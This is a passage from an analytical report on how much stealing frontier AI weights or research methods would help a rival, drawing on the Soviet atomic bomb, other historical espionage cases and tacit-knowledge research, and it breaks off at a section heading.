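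The doubters have a stronger case on methods than on weights. Some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks before others discover them or something better replaces them, and guarding them means restricting how hundreds of people talk and work. Weights can be locked away with much less disruption. Gekker and colleagues recommend developing tamper-resistant hardware for weights and protecting them inside secure parts of a chip while a model runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. Roughly that combination seems sensible for a leader worried about slowing its own research, with stricter protection for the few methods likely to stay valuable for years.

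Threatening thieves with punishment would slow research even less. Gekker and colleagues want the United States to plan its responses to the theft of AI secrets, including sanctions, and to signal in advance that theft will have consequences. But the sanctions in the Ding case came almost three years after he downloaded the files, and a government that expects a stolen model to be decisive may accept the punishment.

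Level 5 may also come too late. Greenblatt's forecast of successful theft assumes that very powerful AI arrives soon. If it arrives before 2031, a leader that started working toward level 5 in 2026 will have slowed its research for years and still lack full protection when it matters most.

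## How much time espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb

No publicly known theft has brought a country closer to the AI frontier, so the best evidence of what a successful theft can do comes from other technologies, and the closest case is the Soviet atomic bomb. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project passed its most important designs to Moscow, and on 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded a close copy of a bomb that the United States had first tested in July 1945. Historians agree that the spying helped, but their estimates of the time it saved range from none to three years.

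### Why a bomb needs both a design and fissile material

An atomic bomb works by splitting heavy atoms. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. If enough of the right material is close together, this chain reaction grows into an explosion. The smallest amount that can keep the reaction going is called the critical mass.

Very few materials are fissile, or suitable for a bomb. Uranium-235 is, but it makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium also works, and a nuclear reactor can make it from the more common kind of uranium. Either way, a country needs tons of uranium and very large factories to get a few kilograms of bomb material.

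A bomb also needs a design that brings the material together quickly, because a mass that becomes critical too slowly blows itself apart before much of it has split. The simplest design is a gun that fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, which the United States used on Hiroshima. This design fails with plutonium, because some plutonium atoms split by themselves and set off the reaction too early. A plutonium bomb, like the one used on Nagasaki, needs implosion, in which explosives all around a core squeeze it inward.

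A country can test its first bomb only when it has both the fissile material and a design. A stolen design therefore brings the test forward only if the material would otherwise have been ready before the design.

### What Moscow learned, and when

In 1940 two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of highly enriched uranium, not tons. The British government set up the MAUD committee to check their calculation. In July 1941 the committee reported that about 25 pounds would be enough and that a bomb was possible within a few years. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London, passed on the report, which reached Moscow in October 1941. President Roosevelt heard the committee's findings the same month and told American scientists to go ahead.

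The report went unused in Moscow. David Holloway, a Stanford historian who wrote the standard history, *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), gave two reasons in a 2018 interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation (*David Holloway's Interview*). The German army was advancing on Moscow, and a weapon three years away could not help. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, also suspected a trap because the material from Cairncross's spy ring seemed too good.

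Soviet physicists already knew a good deal. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated a critical mass of ten kilograms, building on a paper Peierls had published openly, but the German invasion ended their work. Another physicist, Georgii Flerov, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing nuclear research, concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942.

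Stalin ordered a small research project that September, and its scientific leader, Igor Kurchatov, saw the MAUD report in the autumn, about a year after it arrived. Kurchatov wrote that the report was clearly the work of good physicists and that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. Even so, the project grew slowly. Holloway estimates that it had at most about 1,000 people in early 1945, and that May Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more.

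The most valuable secrets came from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, and Ted Hall, the youngest physicist on the project, each told the Soviets that a gun-type bomb would not work with plutonium and that they would need implosion. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to measure, so they could not yet have found this out for themselves. In June 1945 Fuchs gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He also passed on what he knew from his work on gaseous diffusion, which proved to be the best American method of separating uranium-235.

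Accounts differ on how complete this material was. In a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council, Princeton historian Michael Gordin said that about 1,000 pages were very relevant but none gave a scale, so the Soviets could not tell how big their factories had to be. The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) describes "extensive quantitative data" from Fuchs. Both may be right, since such data need not show how large a plant to build.

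The bombing of Hiroshima made the Soviet project urgent. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, Stalin made the bomb the state's top priority and set up a special committee under Beria. His edict also called for more spying on the American program, according to the Wilson Center. Pyotr Kapitsa, one of two scientists on the committee, wrote to Stalin that Beria's approach was beyond the country's means and that a methodical program would be quicker and cheaper. Stalin ignored the advice, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense.

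Kurchatov and Khariton chose to copy the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to work fast. Their experimental reactor started in December 1946, and a larger reactor for making plutonium started in June 1948. Soviet plants produced their first plutonium metal in mid-1949, and the bomb was tested within months.

### Why it took four years with the design in hand

Kurchatov first promised a bomb by 1947. Beria had to tell Stalin that the scientists would miss that date, and after a further delay they tested the bomb in August 1949. The Soviets' speed shocked American officials, but the bomb was about two years behind Moscow's own schedule.

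The main problem was uranium, and in August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would get it. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had secretly cornered 97% of the world's known supply. Few people had ever looked for uranium, whose main use had been in yellow pigment.

A Soviet team that searched occupied Germany in May 1945 found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Khariton, who was on the team, later said Kurchatov estimated it had saved a year in building the experimental reactor. This is a third-hand claim about the reactor, so the saving for the bomb itself may have been smaller. American troops had removed another 1,000 tons of oxide from a part of Germany they were about to hand over to the Soviets. The Soviet uranium shortage eased only after 1946, when the Soviets found large deposits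 in the Erzgebirge mountains in their zone of Germany.

According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet project by 1951. Roughly half of them mined or prospected for uranium. About 200,000 mined it in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and over 100,000 mined or prospected in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 people worked in construction, and only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium.

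Stolen documents did not prevent trouble in the plants either, partly because the builders lacked tacit knowledge. Holloway recalled that problems closed the first plutonium reactor for a year, but the stoppage was probably shorter, since the reactor started in June 1948 and the bomb test came 14 months later. The enrichment plants did worse. They produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, although Fuchs had supplied the theory behind the best American process.

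The American and Soviet programs took almost the same time to get from a working reactor to a bomb test. The Americans started their reactor in December 1942 and tested a bomb 31 months later, and the Soviets took 32 months. A rival with the leader's design can therefore still need as long as the leader did to build everything else. Without spying, though, the Soviets might have taken much longer, because they were working in a ruined country with little uranium.

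### What the Americans published

The United States made some of its knowledge public. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government released the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The censors let through only information that a well-equipped laboratory could work out in one to two years.

The Soviets translated the Smyth report and distributed it widely. Their engineers learned from it how many plants to build, the order of the main processes and what factory workers needed to know. Soviet physicists also drew conclusions from what Smyth had left out. The physicist Leo Szilard complained that the report showed "the road along which any other nations will have to travel" (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011, *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*).

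Beria allowed only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies to read the spies' material, and they had to sign a promise not to pass it on. Kurchatov used it to steer colleagues without telling them where his ideas came from, and gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. Many Soviet physicists learned only in the late 1980s how much of the work had relied on espionage.

Hiroshima also showed the Soviets, without any spying, that a bomb could work, which American scientists had been unsure of until about 1943. Any estimate of what the spies contributed therefore has to compare the real Soviet program with a hypothetical one that had no spies but did have the Smyth Report and the news of Hiroshima. Barton Bernstein, one of Schweber's co-authors, thinks it is still unclear how much the Smyth Report sped up the Soviet bomb. If he is right, it is also unclear how much the spies added.

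### Estimates of the time saved

Many accounts say that espionage saved the Soviets one to two years. The figure goes back at least to November 1950, when Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, used it in a magazine interview. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950), a New Zealand newspaper report on the interview, shows that Dean was talking about Fuchs alone. Dean said that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb and that Fuchs "knew all about it". The report gives no calculation for the figure, and American officials then knew very little about the inner workings of the Soviet program. The estimate was still in use in 1994, when the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wrote that spies may have saved about two years, "according to some estimates".

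In April 1951 the Joint Committee's staff estimated that four people, Fuchs, Bruno Pontecorvo, Allan Nunn May and David Greenglass, had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. They reasoned that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned from spies by the end of 1945, the American program would have been at least 18 months further along by 1951.

But the two countries were short of different things. The Americans had enough uranium but lacked knowledge, so they built three kinds of plant for separating uranium-235 when the best one would have been enough. The Soviets lacked uranium, which more knowledge could not supply. Holloway adds that the Soviets also pursued every route to the bomb, so the spies did not save them from all the wasted effort the committee had in mind. The committee also counted Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled to the Soviet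 Union in 1950, without proof that he had spied before then. Nothing he revealed after fleeing could have affected the 1949 test. The committee left out Hall, whose spying became public only in the 1990s.

Holloway's estimate is higher. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, he wrote that the best estimates suggest the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies that espionage saved two to three years. He based this on the country's strong schools of physics and radiochemistry, its competent engineers and its prewar research on chain reactions. This is an expert's judgment rather than a calculation from a schedule of each stage.

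The Soviet uranium program supports Holloway's date. The Soviets had highly enriched uranium by 1951, and a gun-type uranium bomb does not need implosion, so they could have had a bomb soon afterward even if they had never solved implosion. But Fuchs's information may have helped with the enrichment, so without any spies this route might also have taken longer.

Gordin doubts that the spies saved any time overall. Beria feared disinformation and had several laboratories check every piece of stolen data two or three times. Translators also had to put the data into Russian. Much of it was incomplete or out of date. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Gordin suggests that this work may have used up whatever time the secrets saved, but concedes that the secrets removed a lot of uncertainty. He told the Carnegie Council that with public information alone the Soviets would probably have had the bomb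 "in not much longer".

But checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one, and the reports from Fuchs and Hall confirmed each other. Soviet scientists also checked the design while others were still mining uranium and building reactors. If the design was ready before the plutonium, checking it did not delay the test.

The same reasoning allows a rough check on all these estimates. Without spies, Soviet scientists would have had to make some plutonium before discovering that a plutonium gun fails. Los Alamos abandoned its plutonium gun in July 1944, when research on implosion was already under way, and tested an implosion bomb a year later. Suppose the Soviets had made the same discovery when their plutonium reactor started in June 1948. If they had then needed one year, as Los Alamos did, they would have had a design by mid-1949 and lost no time. If they had needed two, the test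 would have come about ten months late. Even the earlier of Holloway's dates would require three years of work on implosion.

This covers only the secret of implosion. The spies also supplied data on reactors and enrichment, and gave the Soviets the confidence to plan for plutonium before they had made any. With some time added for that help, an estimate of one to two years seems reasonable, though Dean gave little reason for it. Three years is possible, and Gordin's estimate of zero is hard to rule out.

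### How long Americans expected their monopoly to last

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and its planners needed to know how long its monopoly would last. Gordin collects their forecasts, some of which appear below.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, more likely 1965 |
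| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

A few people instead underestimated how long the Soviets would need. Senator Arthur Vandenberg wrote in December 1945 that they might need only two years, but within six months he was saying up to five.

People with more access to secrets tended to expect a longer American monopoly on the bomb. Groves knew he controlled nearly all the known uranium, and he correctly expected mining and industry to be the hardest part. He did not foresee how much Stalin would take from a starving country to get a bomb. The physicists' estimates were closer, partly because they had met their Soviet colleagues and respected them.

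According to a later account published by the CIA, its analysts had failed to allow for espionage, published information, captured German scientists and the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work. Their 1948 forecast put the probable date of the first Soviet bomb almost four years too late, a bigger error than any estimate of the time that spies saved. The shock of the 1949 test is therefore a poor measure of how much the spies achieved, since much of it came from underrating what the Soviet state could do by itself.

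### What ending the monopoly changed

After their first test, the Soviets could build an atomic bomb, but they still had far fewer bombs than the United States. They had exploded their only one, so for a time they had none. Declassified American figures put the US stockpile at about 170 bombs in 1949 and 300 in 1950. By 1953 it had reached about 1,000, and Holloway estimates that the Soviet stockpile was about a tenth as large in 1954.

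Raymond Franck writes in the foreword to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001) that American strategy had assumed a nuclear monopoly for most of the next decade. The Soviet test came at least five years earlier than that strategy assumed. In January 1950 President Truman approved a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, which some American officials and scientists had wanted for years. A rival that catches up may therefore cause the leader to speed up its own work.

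The test may also have helped to start the Korean War. In 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared the United States would intervene, but in 1950 he agreed. Gordin told the Carnegie Council that a lot of evidence points to the Soviet bomb as a major motive for the attack, although the picture remains unclear while North Korea's archives are closed. The communist victory in China in 1949 is another possible reason Stalin changed his mind. Schweber and Wellerstein also warn that Gordin's book overstates the importance of a single test.

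If the bomb did matter to Stalin's decision to approve the North Korean invasion, even a small saving of time was important. The invasion began in June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet test. If espionage saved even one year, then without it the Soviet Union would not yet have had a bomb when the invasion began. A few months could likewise matter a great deal in AI if a government has to make an irreversible decision in that period.

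### How far the comparison with AI holds

The bomb program and AI development have similar inputs.

| Atomic bomb | AI | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and the plants that process it | Chips and data centers | Spies cannot copy them |
| Bomb designs | Research methods | A few pages can convey the main idea |
| The Smyth Report | Published papers | The leader gives some knowledge away |
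| A finished bomb | Model weights | The product is ready to use |

Groves's control of uranium resembles American export controls on chips. In both cases the leader tried to deny its rival a physical input because it could not keep all its knowledge secret. But uranium turned out to be fairly common, and the Soviets got enough of it by sending hundreds of thousands of people to mine it. China has to get advanced chips from abroad or make them, and its own industry produces far less than Nvidia, so a chip shortage could last longer than the Soviet uranium shortage did.

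The Soviet case is most informative about stolen methods. The first Soviet test came 4.1 years after the first American one. If espionage saved one to two years, the lag would otherwise have been 5.1 to 6.1 years, so espionage cut it by between a fifth and a third. Holloway's estimate implies a cut of between a third and two-fifths. In the earlier calculation for AI, a rival that stole all the leader's methods but no chips also cut its lag by about a third. The match is partly luck, since the AI figure depends on uncertain growth rates, but in both cases most of the lag remained because of the physical inputs.

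Bomb designs kept their value much longer than AI methods do. The Soviets received the implosion design in 1945, and the bomb they built from it four years later could still destroy a city. An AI model that is four years old at the end of 2026 dates from the first weeks of ChatGPT and is of little use against current models. One well-timed set of thefts could be enough for the Soviet bomb project, but it would not let a rival keep up in AI.

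A government that stole AI methods would also face Beria's problem with secrecy. It would have to show the methods to engineers before it could benefit, and each additional reader would make the victim more likely to find out. If it showed them to only a few people, as Beria did, most of its researchers would keep working on problems the victim had already solved.

The comparison does not hold for weights, because Soviet spies could steal a description of the plutonium bomb but not the plutonium, which took reactors, mines and four years to make. Weights are the equivalent of the plutonium, but a thief can send them electronically and copy them as often as needed. The thief still needs chips to run the model.

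A thief can also check stolen weights far more easily than Beria could check a bomb design. Soviet scientists could not be certain the design worked until they had built and detonated a bomb. Anyone with suitable hardware can load a stolen model, give it a few hundred problems and know within a day roughly how good it is.

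## Why stolen designs often need the thief's own expertise

A stolen research method is useless until the thief's own engineers get it to work, whereas a stolen model is useful as soon as the thief can run it. Stealing a method therefore closes a rival's gap only if the rival has engineers who can do this, and in several earlier thefts the work took them years.

### Skill that nobody has written down

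Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* describes how the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi divide knowledge into explicit and tacit. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so a spy can copy it as a document or computer file. Tacit knowledge hasn't been put in that form, and perhaps some of it can't be. The former US defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen," as quoted in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine. People mostly learn tacit knowledge by working beside someone who has it, or they rediscover it by trial and error.

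A thief with enough experience can fill the gaps in stolen instructions. Economists call the ability to use outside knowledge absorptive capacity, and companies and countries build it mainly through their own research and production. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, 2014 testimony to the USCC, a congressional commission on China, attributes the better quality of Chinese weapons to both access to foreign technology, some of it through espionage, and China's improved ability to manufacture.

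Rivals that are far behind have the most to learn from stolen secrets, but they are also the least able to use them. A close rival can use them but would soon have worked out many of them anyway.

### Evidence from nuclear weapons design

A 1995 study by MacKenzie and Spinardi, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), examines how much tacit knowledge it takes to design a nuclear weapon. It begins with Los Alamos, where the physicists expected an easy job. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, wrote in May 1942 that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work was engineering, such as molding high explosives without cracks or bubbles.

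MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said even these left out important physics. They considered a prediction of a bomb's power "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the result. A new designer with a background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and found it impossible.

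Other countries' bomb programs also suggest this, especially Britain's, because the British had far more than documents. More than 20 scientists from the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, and after the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, they helped write a manual from memory. The British program still took five years, from 1947 to 1952, longer than the Manhattan Project. None of the British scientists knew how to make a crucible that could withstand molten plutonium. The explosive castings shrank unevenly, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

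Pakistan reportedly received the detailed design of a bomb that China had tested successfully in 1966, but still needed several years to master implosion. Iraq bought furnaces, high-speed cameras and computer programs relevant to weapons design, but its program, which began in the mid-1970s, still had no settled design by the 1991 Gulf War, largely because it lacked skilled people.

### How strong this evidence is

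MacKenzie and Spinardi raise most of the objections themselves. Many of the designers they interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and stressing the importance of judgment developed through testing helped their case. But the few who favored a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered. Most interviewees had also worked on compact, advanced weapons, which leave less room for error than simpler bombs.

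A more serious problem is that nearly every country had to make its own plutonium or enriched uranium while it worked on the design, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Britain had less money for producing the material, and other parts of the government were slow to release skilled staff. Iraq lost a reactor to an Israeli air raid in 1981. The Soviet program was short of uranium, as the previous section described. These delays would have occurred even if their scientists had known exactly how to build a bomb.

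The test results also cast some doubt on the theory. Outside the United States, every country's first test seems to have worked. The failures came at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, whose first two bombs fizzled in 1953. Its staff could read Los Alamos's documents, but they had deliberately tried something new instead of copying. Of the four countries that built hydrogen bombs after the United States, three moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans had.

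The study therefore shows that copying a bomb takes a great deal of skilled work, but it doesn't measure how many months a lack of skill adds. It also describes countries building their first bomb, whereas a rival that already makes a slightly worse version of the same product is in a much better position to use a stolen design.

### A stolen design that did not work

Skill also matters because the thief may have to find the victim's mistakes. In April 1946 Klaus Fuchs attended a secret conference at Los Alamos on the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller's design at the time was a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. An atomic bomb would heat some of the deuterium until its atoms fused, and the heat from this fusion would spread through the rest. Fuchs passed information about this work to Moscow.

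In 1950 American scientists found that neither step would work. Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated that lighting the fuel would take far more tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, than Teller had assumed. Making one kilogram of tritium in a reactor meant forgoing about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Ulam and Enrico Fermi then found that even if the fuel lit, it would probably lose heat faster than fusion could replace it. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) quotes a 1952 memorandum in which the physicist Hans Bethe wrote that a Soviet program based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure."

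Russian archives later showed that Bethe was largely right. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) reports that Soviet scientists worked in vain on this American design, which they called the "tube," until early 1954. They took more than three years longer than the Americans to give it up. They arrived only then at the design that works, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses the fusion fuel. Teller and Ulam had found it in 1951.

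A thief can have the right idea for years before knowing enough to recognize its importance. Fuchs had also given the Soviets the idea of compression by radiation, but in the late 1940s their scientists did not see why it mattered, nor did Teller or Ulam until 1951.

The information first got the Soviets interested in a hydrogen bomb, and Teller argued in reply to Bethe that they could have modified the early ideas into something workable. They also had physicists who did not depend on Fuchs, and without them they would have had only the tube. In August 1953 they tested a different kind of hydrogen bomb, Andrei Sakharov's "layer cake," which was an original Soviet design.

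Hirsch and Mathews suggest that the Soviets instead got the real secret by analyzing fallout from the first American hydrogen bomb test in November 1952, and Bethe thought this likely. But Holloway reports Russian evidence that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from that test.

### A bomber, a centrifuge and a jet engine

The quickest success was the Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber. In 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, and the Soviets kept them. Stalin ordered a copy in 1945, and the result, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947. Soviet factories built more than 800.

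The Soviets had the finished aircraft, which engineers could take apart and measure piece by piece, and a large, experienced aircraft industry. They still had to adapt the design. American metal came in thicknesses measured in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills rolled it in millimeters, so engineers had to recalculate the strength of many parts. The Soviets used their own type of engine, descended from American ones they had built under license since the 1930s.

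Even so, the Tu-4 took about two years from Stalin's order to its first flight, as long as Boeing had needed for the original B-29. By copying, the Soviets avoided the risk that their own design would fail, and probably saved some years of work. But the Tu-4 first flew almost five years after the B-29, and by the end of 1947 the Americans were flying a prototype jet bomber.

Pakistan had a harder time with centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas so that the heavier atoms drift outward. The rotors turn about a thousand times a second, and a slight imbalance can wreck one. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to the European enrichment company Urenco. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which companies made the parts. Pakistan enriched its first small amount of uranium in 1978 but did not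 have enough for a bomb until around the mid-1980s. Khan's network later sold the same technology to Libya, which had far fewer capable engineers and gave up its program in 2003 without having enriched any uranium.

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become so much more complex that copying them is harder and no longer saves time or money. Germany could build a battleship comparable to the British *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but a century later China was struggling to match American stealth fighters.

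Jet engines are a main example of designs that need the thief's own expertise. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) points out that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a fighter with only one engine. The turbine blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of their own metal, so tiny flaws in casting or cooling can destroy them. A stolen drawing gives the shape of the blade, but the thief still has to learn how to make thousands of them without flaws.

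Since then China has replaced the Russian engines in its J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese ones, so this lack of skill delayed China for years but did not stop it. Gilli and Gilli also chose one of the hardest products to copy. Mistakes in AI development are less dangerous, because a failed training run wastes time and money but does not crash an aircraft. But the largest runs are too expensive for a developer to learn by repeating them many times.

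### What East German spying achieved

These are all single projects, and a different selection might give a different impression. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) measured the effect of spying on the whole economy of communist East Germany.

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that its informants collected in the West. It lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989, with keywords describing each item. The median informant supplied four items, while the most productive, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, supplied 5,344.

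Glitz and Meyersson used the 2,000 most common keywords to assign the items to 16 industries. They calculated each industry's total factor productivity in East and West Germany, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. They then tested whether East German industries that received more stolen information, relative to their output, narrowed the productivity gap with West Germany more over the next three years. They accounted for how large each gap already was and for patent applications in both countries, a stand-in for ordinary research.

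The Stasi might have targeted industries that were about to catch up anyway. To check, the two economists repeated the analysis using only variation from informants already active in 1970, and again using cases where productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps often because they retired or changed jobs. Both checks gave larger effects than the main estimate. The spying also did not predict productivity in 18 other developed countries, as the economists expected, since East Germany did not share its secrets with those countries.

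They concluded that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if East Germany reached a third of the West German level with spying, it would have reached 29% without it. According to a think tank's summary, ITIF (2022), an increase of one standard deviation in stolen information narrowed an industry's gap by 7.3 percentage points. The overall figure depends a good deal on how the analysis is done. A 2017 draft put the average gap at 189% and estimated that it would have been only 6.3 percentage points wider without spying.

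East Germany benefited from the spying but was still far behind West Germany after two decades of it. Most of the benefit came from a relatively small number of high-quality items. The effect was strongest in industries that were already close to the West German level, which is consistent with the idea that a thief needs expertise to use stolen knowledge.

Electronics, one of the industries furthest behind, looks like an exception. Glitz and Meyersson estimate in their 2017 draft that its productivity gap was 416% and would have been 562% without spying. But about two-thirds of the items they could classify concerned computers and electronics, so the volume of material may explain much of the gain.

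Memory chips show the limits of that approach. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena, formally asked the Stasi for samples of a one-megabit chip and documents about it. The Stasi had a branch office inside the company, and in 1988 its sources delivered manufacturing information and a sample. Zeiss produced its own samples that year, but East Germany never managed to mass-produce the chip, which Japanese companies had been selling for years.

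Spying also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. When an industry received more stolen information, its patent applications fell. Meyersson told a journalist that espionage was a way to keep up but "not a strategy to become a world leader," according to OODA Loop, a technology and security site. However, patents may be a poor measure of useful research in a planned economy. *Innovation Under Central Planning*, a student thesis (Frieling, 2021), found no significant link between East German patents and later productivity growth.

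Studies of more recent spying have looked mostly at the victims. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known incidents involving American companies. China was the beneficiary in 80% of them. When the spying succeeded, the company's revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years, but there was no similar drop when it failed. American exports in the affected industries fell by 40% over a decade, though Chinese exporters did not visibly gain a larger share of the world market.

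This could mean that Chinese companies struggled to use what they took, or equally that they used it to sell more at home, which export figures would miss. The fall in victims' research is more worrying for a leader, because theft could then narrow the gap by slowing the leader as well as helping the rival. In AI, theft would probably reduce the victim's research only if the rival sold products based on what it stole, because a government that ran a stolen model in secret would not take the victim's customers.

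### What a thief needs to know to use stolen AI

Running a stolen model takes skills that are now common. Thousands of engineers run large open-weight models with free software, and DeepSeek has published some of its own tools for doing so efficiently. The thief might have to work out details of an unfamiliar network, but could infer much of the design from how the numbers in the file are arranged. Stealing the developer's software as well would save most of that work. Moving the model to a different type of chip would take longer, because the original software may depend on hardware that the thief cannot get.

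A competent team could probably do all this in a few weeks to a few months, so the one- and two-month delays in the earlier calculation are plausible for a country with a strong AI industry. A country without one could hire or train enough people to do it, but would take longer.

Rebuilding the training process is much harder. The code depends on the victim's data stores, chip clusters and internal tools, which the thief doesn't have. The victim's staff may never have recorded why they chose a setting, or which settings failed. The stolen notes may also describe promising ideas that the victim is about to abandon, as happened with Teller's first hydrogen bomb design. A thief can find this out only through experiments, which use scarce computing power.

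These delays can reduce or eliminate the benefit of theft. In the earlier calculation, the rival that most resembled China had methods eight months old, and stealing the leader's methods cut its lag from eight months to five. If its engineers needed four months to get the stolen methods working, it would be about six and a half months behind, so the theft would save about one and a half months instead of three. If they needed eight months, the theft would save nothing, because the rival would have found the same methods by itself by then.

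Relying on theft could also leave the rival worse off later if it neglected its own research, as East Germany apparently did. If its methods improved 20% more slowly as a result, its own models would fall behind by about one additional month each year, and it would discover this when the thefts stopped. But Chinese companies compete hard with each other, and most would never see what their government had stolen, so they would have little reason to cut back on research.

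### Whether Chinese laboratories have the skills

The best evidence that Chinese labs have this expertise is the models they have built. Their released models trail American ones by only months, even though the labs have far less computing power. DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier version because of a serious fault while training its V3 model in 2024. Researchers elsewhere, including in the United States, have adopted a training method that DeepSeek published. Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and others have also built strong models.

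There are two reasons to discount this record a little. First, some Chinese models may owe part of their ability to distillation, in which case their scores overstate how well the developers understand training. Second, nobody in China has publicly trained a model on as much compute as the largest American runs. Engineers learn by experience to handle the problems that appear only at that scale, such as keeping a run stable across far more chips. A Chinese laboratory with a full set of stolen instructions might therefore still lose months on its first run of that size.

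Even so, China in 2026 is much more like the Soviet aircraft industry in 1945 than like Iraq or Libya. It can almost certainly run stolen weights, and it could probably use most stolen methods within months. Its skill also limits how much it gains from theft, because its laboratories would find many of the methods themselves. Most other countries could run a stolen frontier model with some help, but few could improve it or train its successor.

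AI also differs from all the historical cases in that a stolen model can itself help the thief's staff. A capable model can read unfamiliar code, explain it and write a version for different chips. This is one reason Ryan Greenblatt ranked skill below computing power as an obstacle. It is less clear that a model could supply the judgment the victim's researchers have built up, unless those researchers had trained it on records of their work.

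### What new staff bring that files do not

A rival can hire people who have the knowledge that Carter said cannot be stolen. Kao and Tadepalli recount that the American chemical industry reached the technological frontier in the 19th century by hiring German chemists who brought trade secrets with them. An experienced AI researcher brings a feel for training runs and remembers which ideas the old employer tried and dropped. Someone who had worked on the American hydrogen bomb in 1950 could have spared the Soviets years of work on the tube, but Fuchs had left Los Alamos in 1946.

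One person knows only part of the work, however. The British had more than 20 people at Los Alamos and still came away knowing little about plutonium metallurgy. The weapons designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed also described judgment as shared by a group, with senior designers reviewing the ideas of younger ones. Hiring several people from one team would probably help a rival more than hiring the same number from different teams. The strict compartments that RAND's higher security levels require would reduce what any one hire could bring.

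Much of this movement of researchers is legal. In 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, hired Wu Yonghui from Google to lead basic AI research, and Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. Neither move involved publicly known theft. Researchers who change employers aren't allowed to take documents or reveal trade secrets, but they still bring their experience with them.

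A leader could try to prevent this by employing fewer foreigners, but Kao and Tadepalli found that American companies hired as many Chinese graduates with advanced technical degrees after an espionage incident as before. Pushing foreign experts out can also give the rival the expertise it lacks. In the 1950s the United States held Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, on suspicion of being a communist. In 1955 it let him go to China, where he went on to lead the missile program.

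## What stolen weights are worth without equal computing power

Even a thief that quickly gets a stolen model running can run only as many copies as its chips allow. One copy needs a single large server, but a million copies need several hundred thousand advanced chips, which is a heavy demand on a country as short of them as China.

### From a file to a working service

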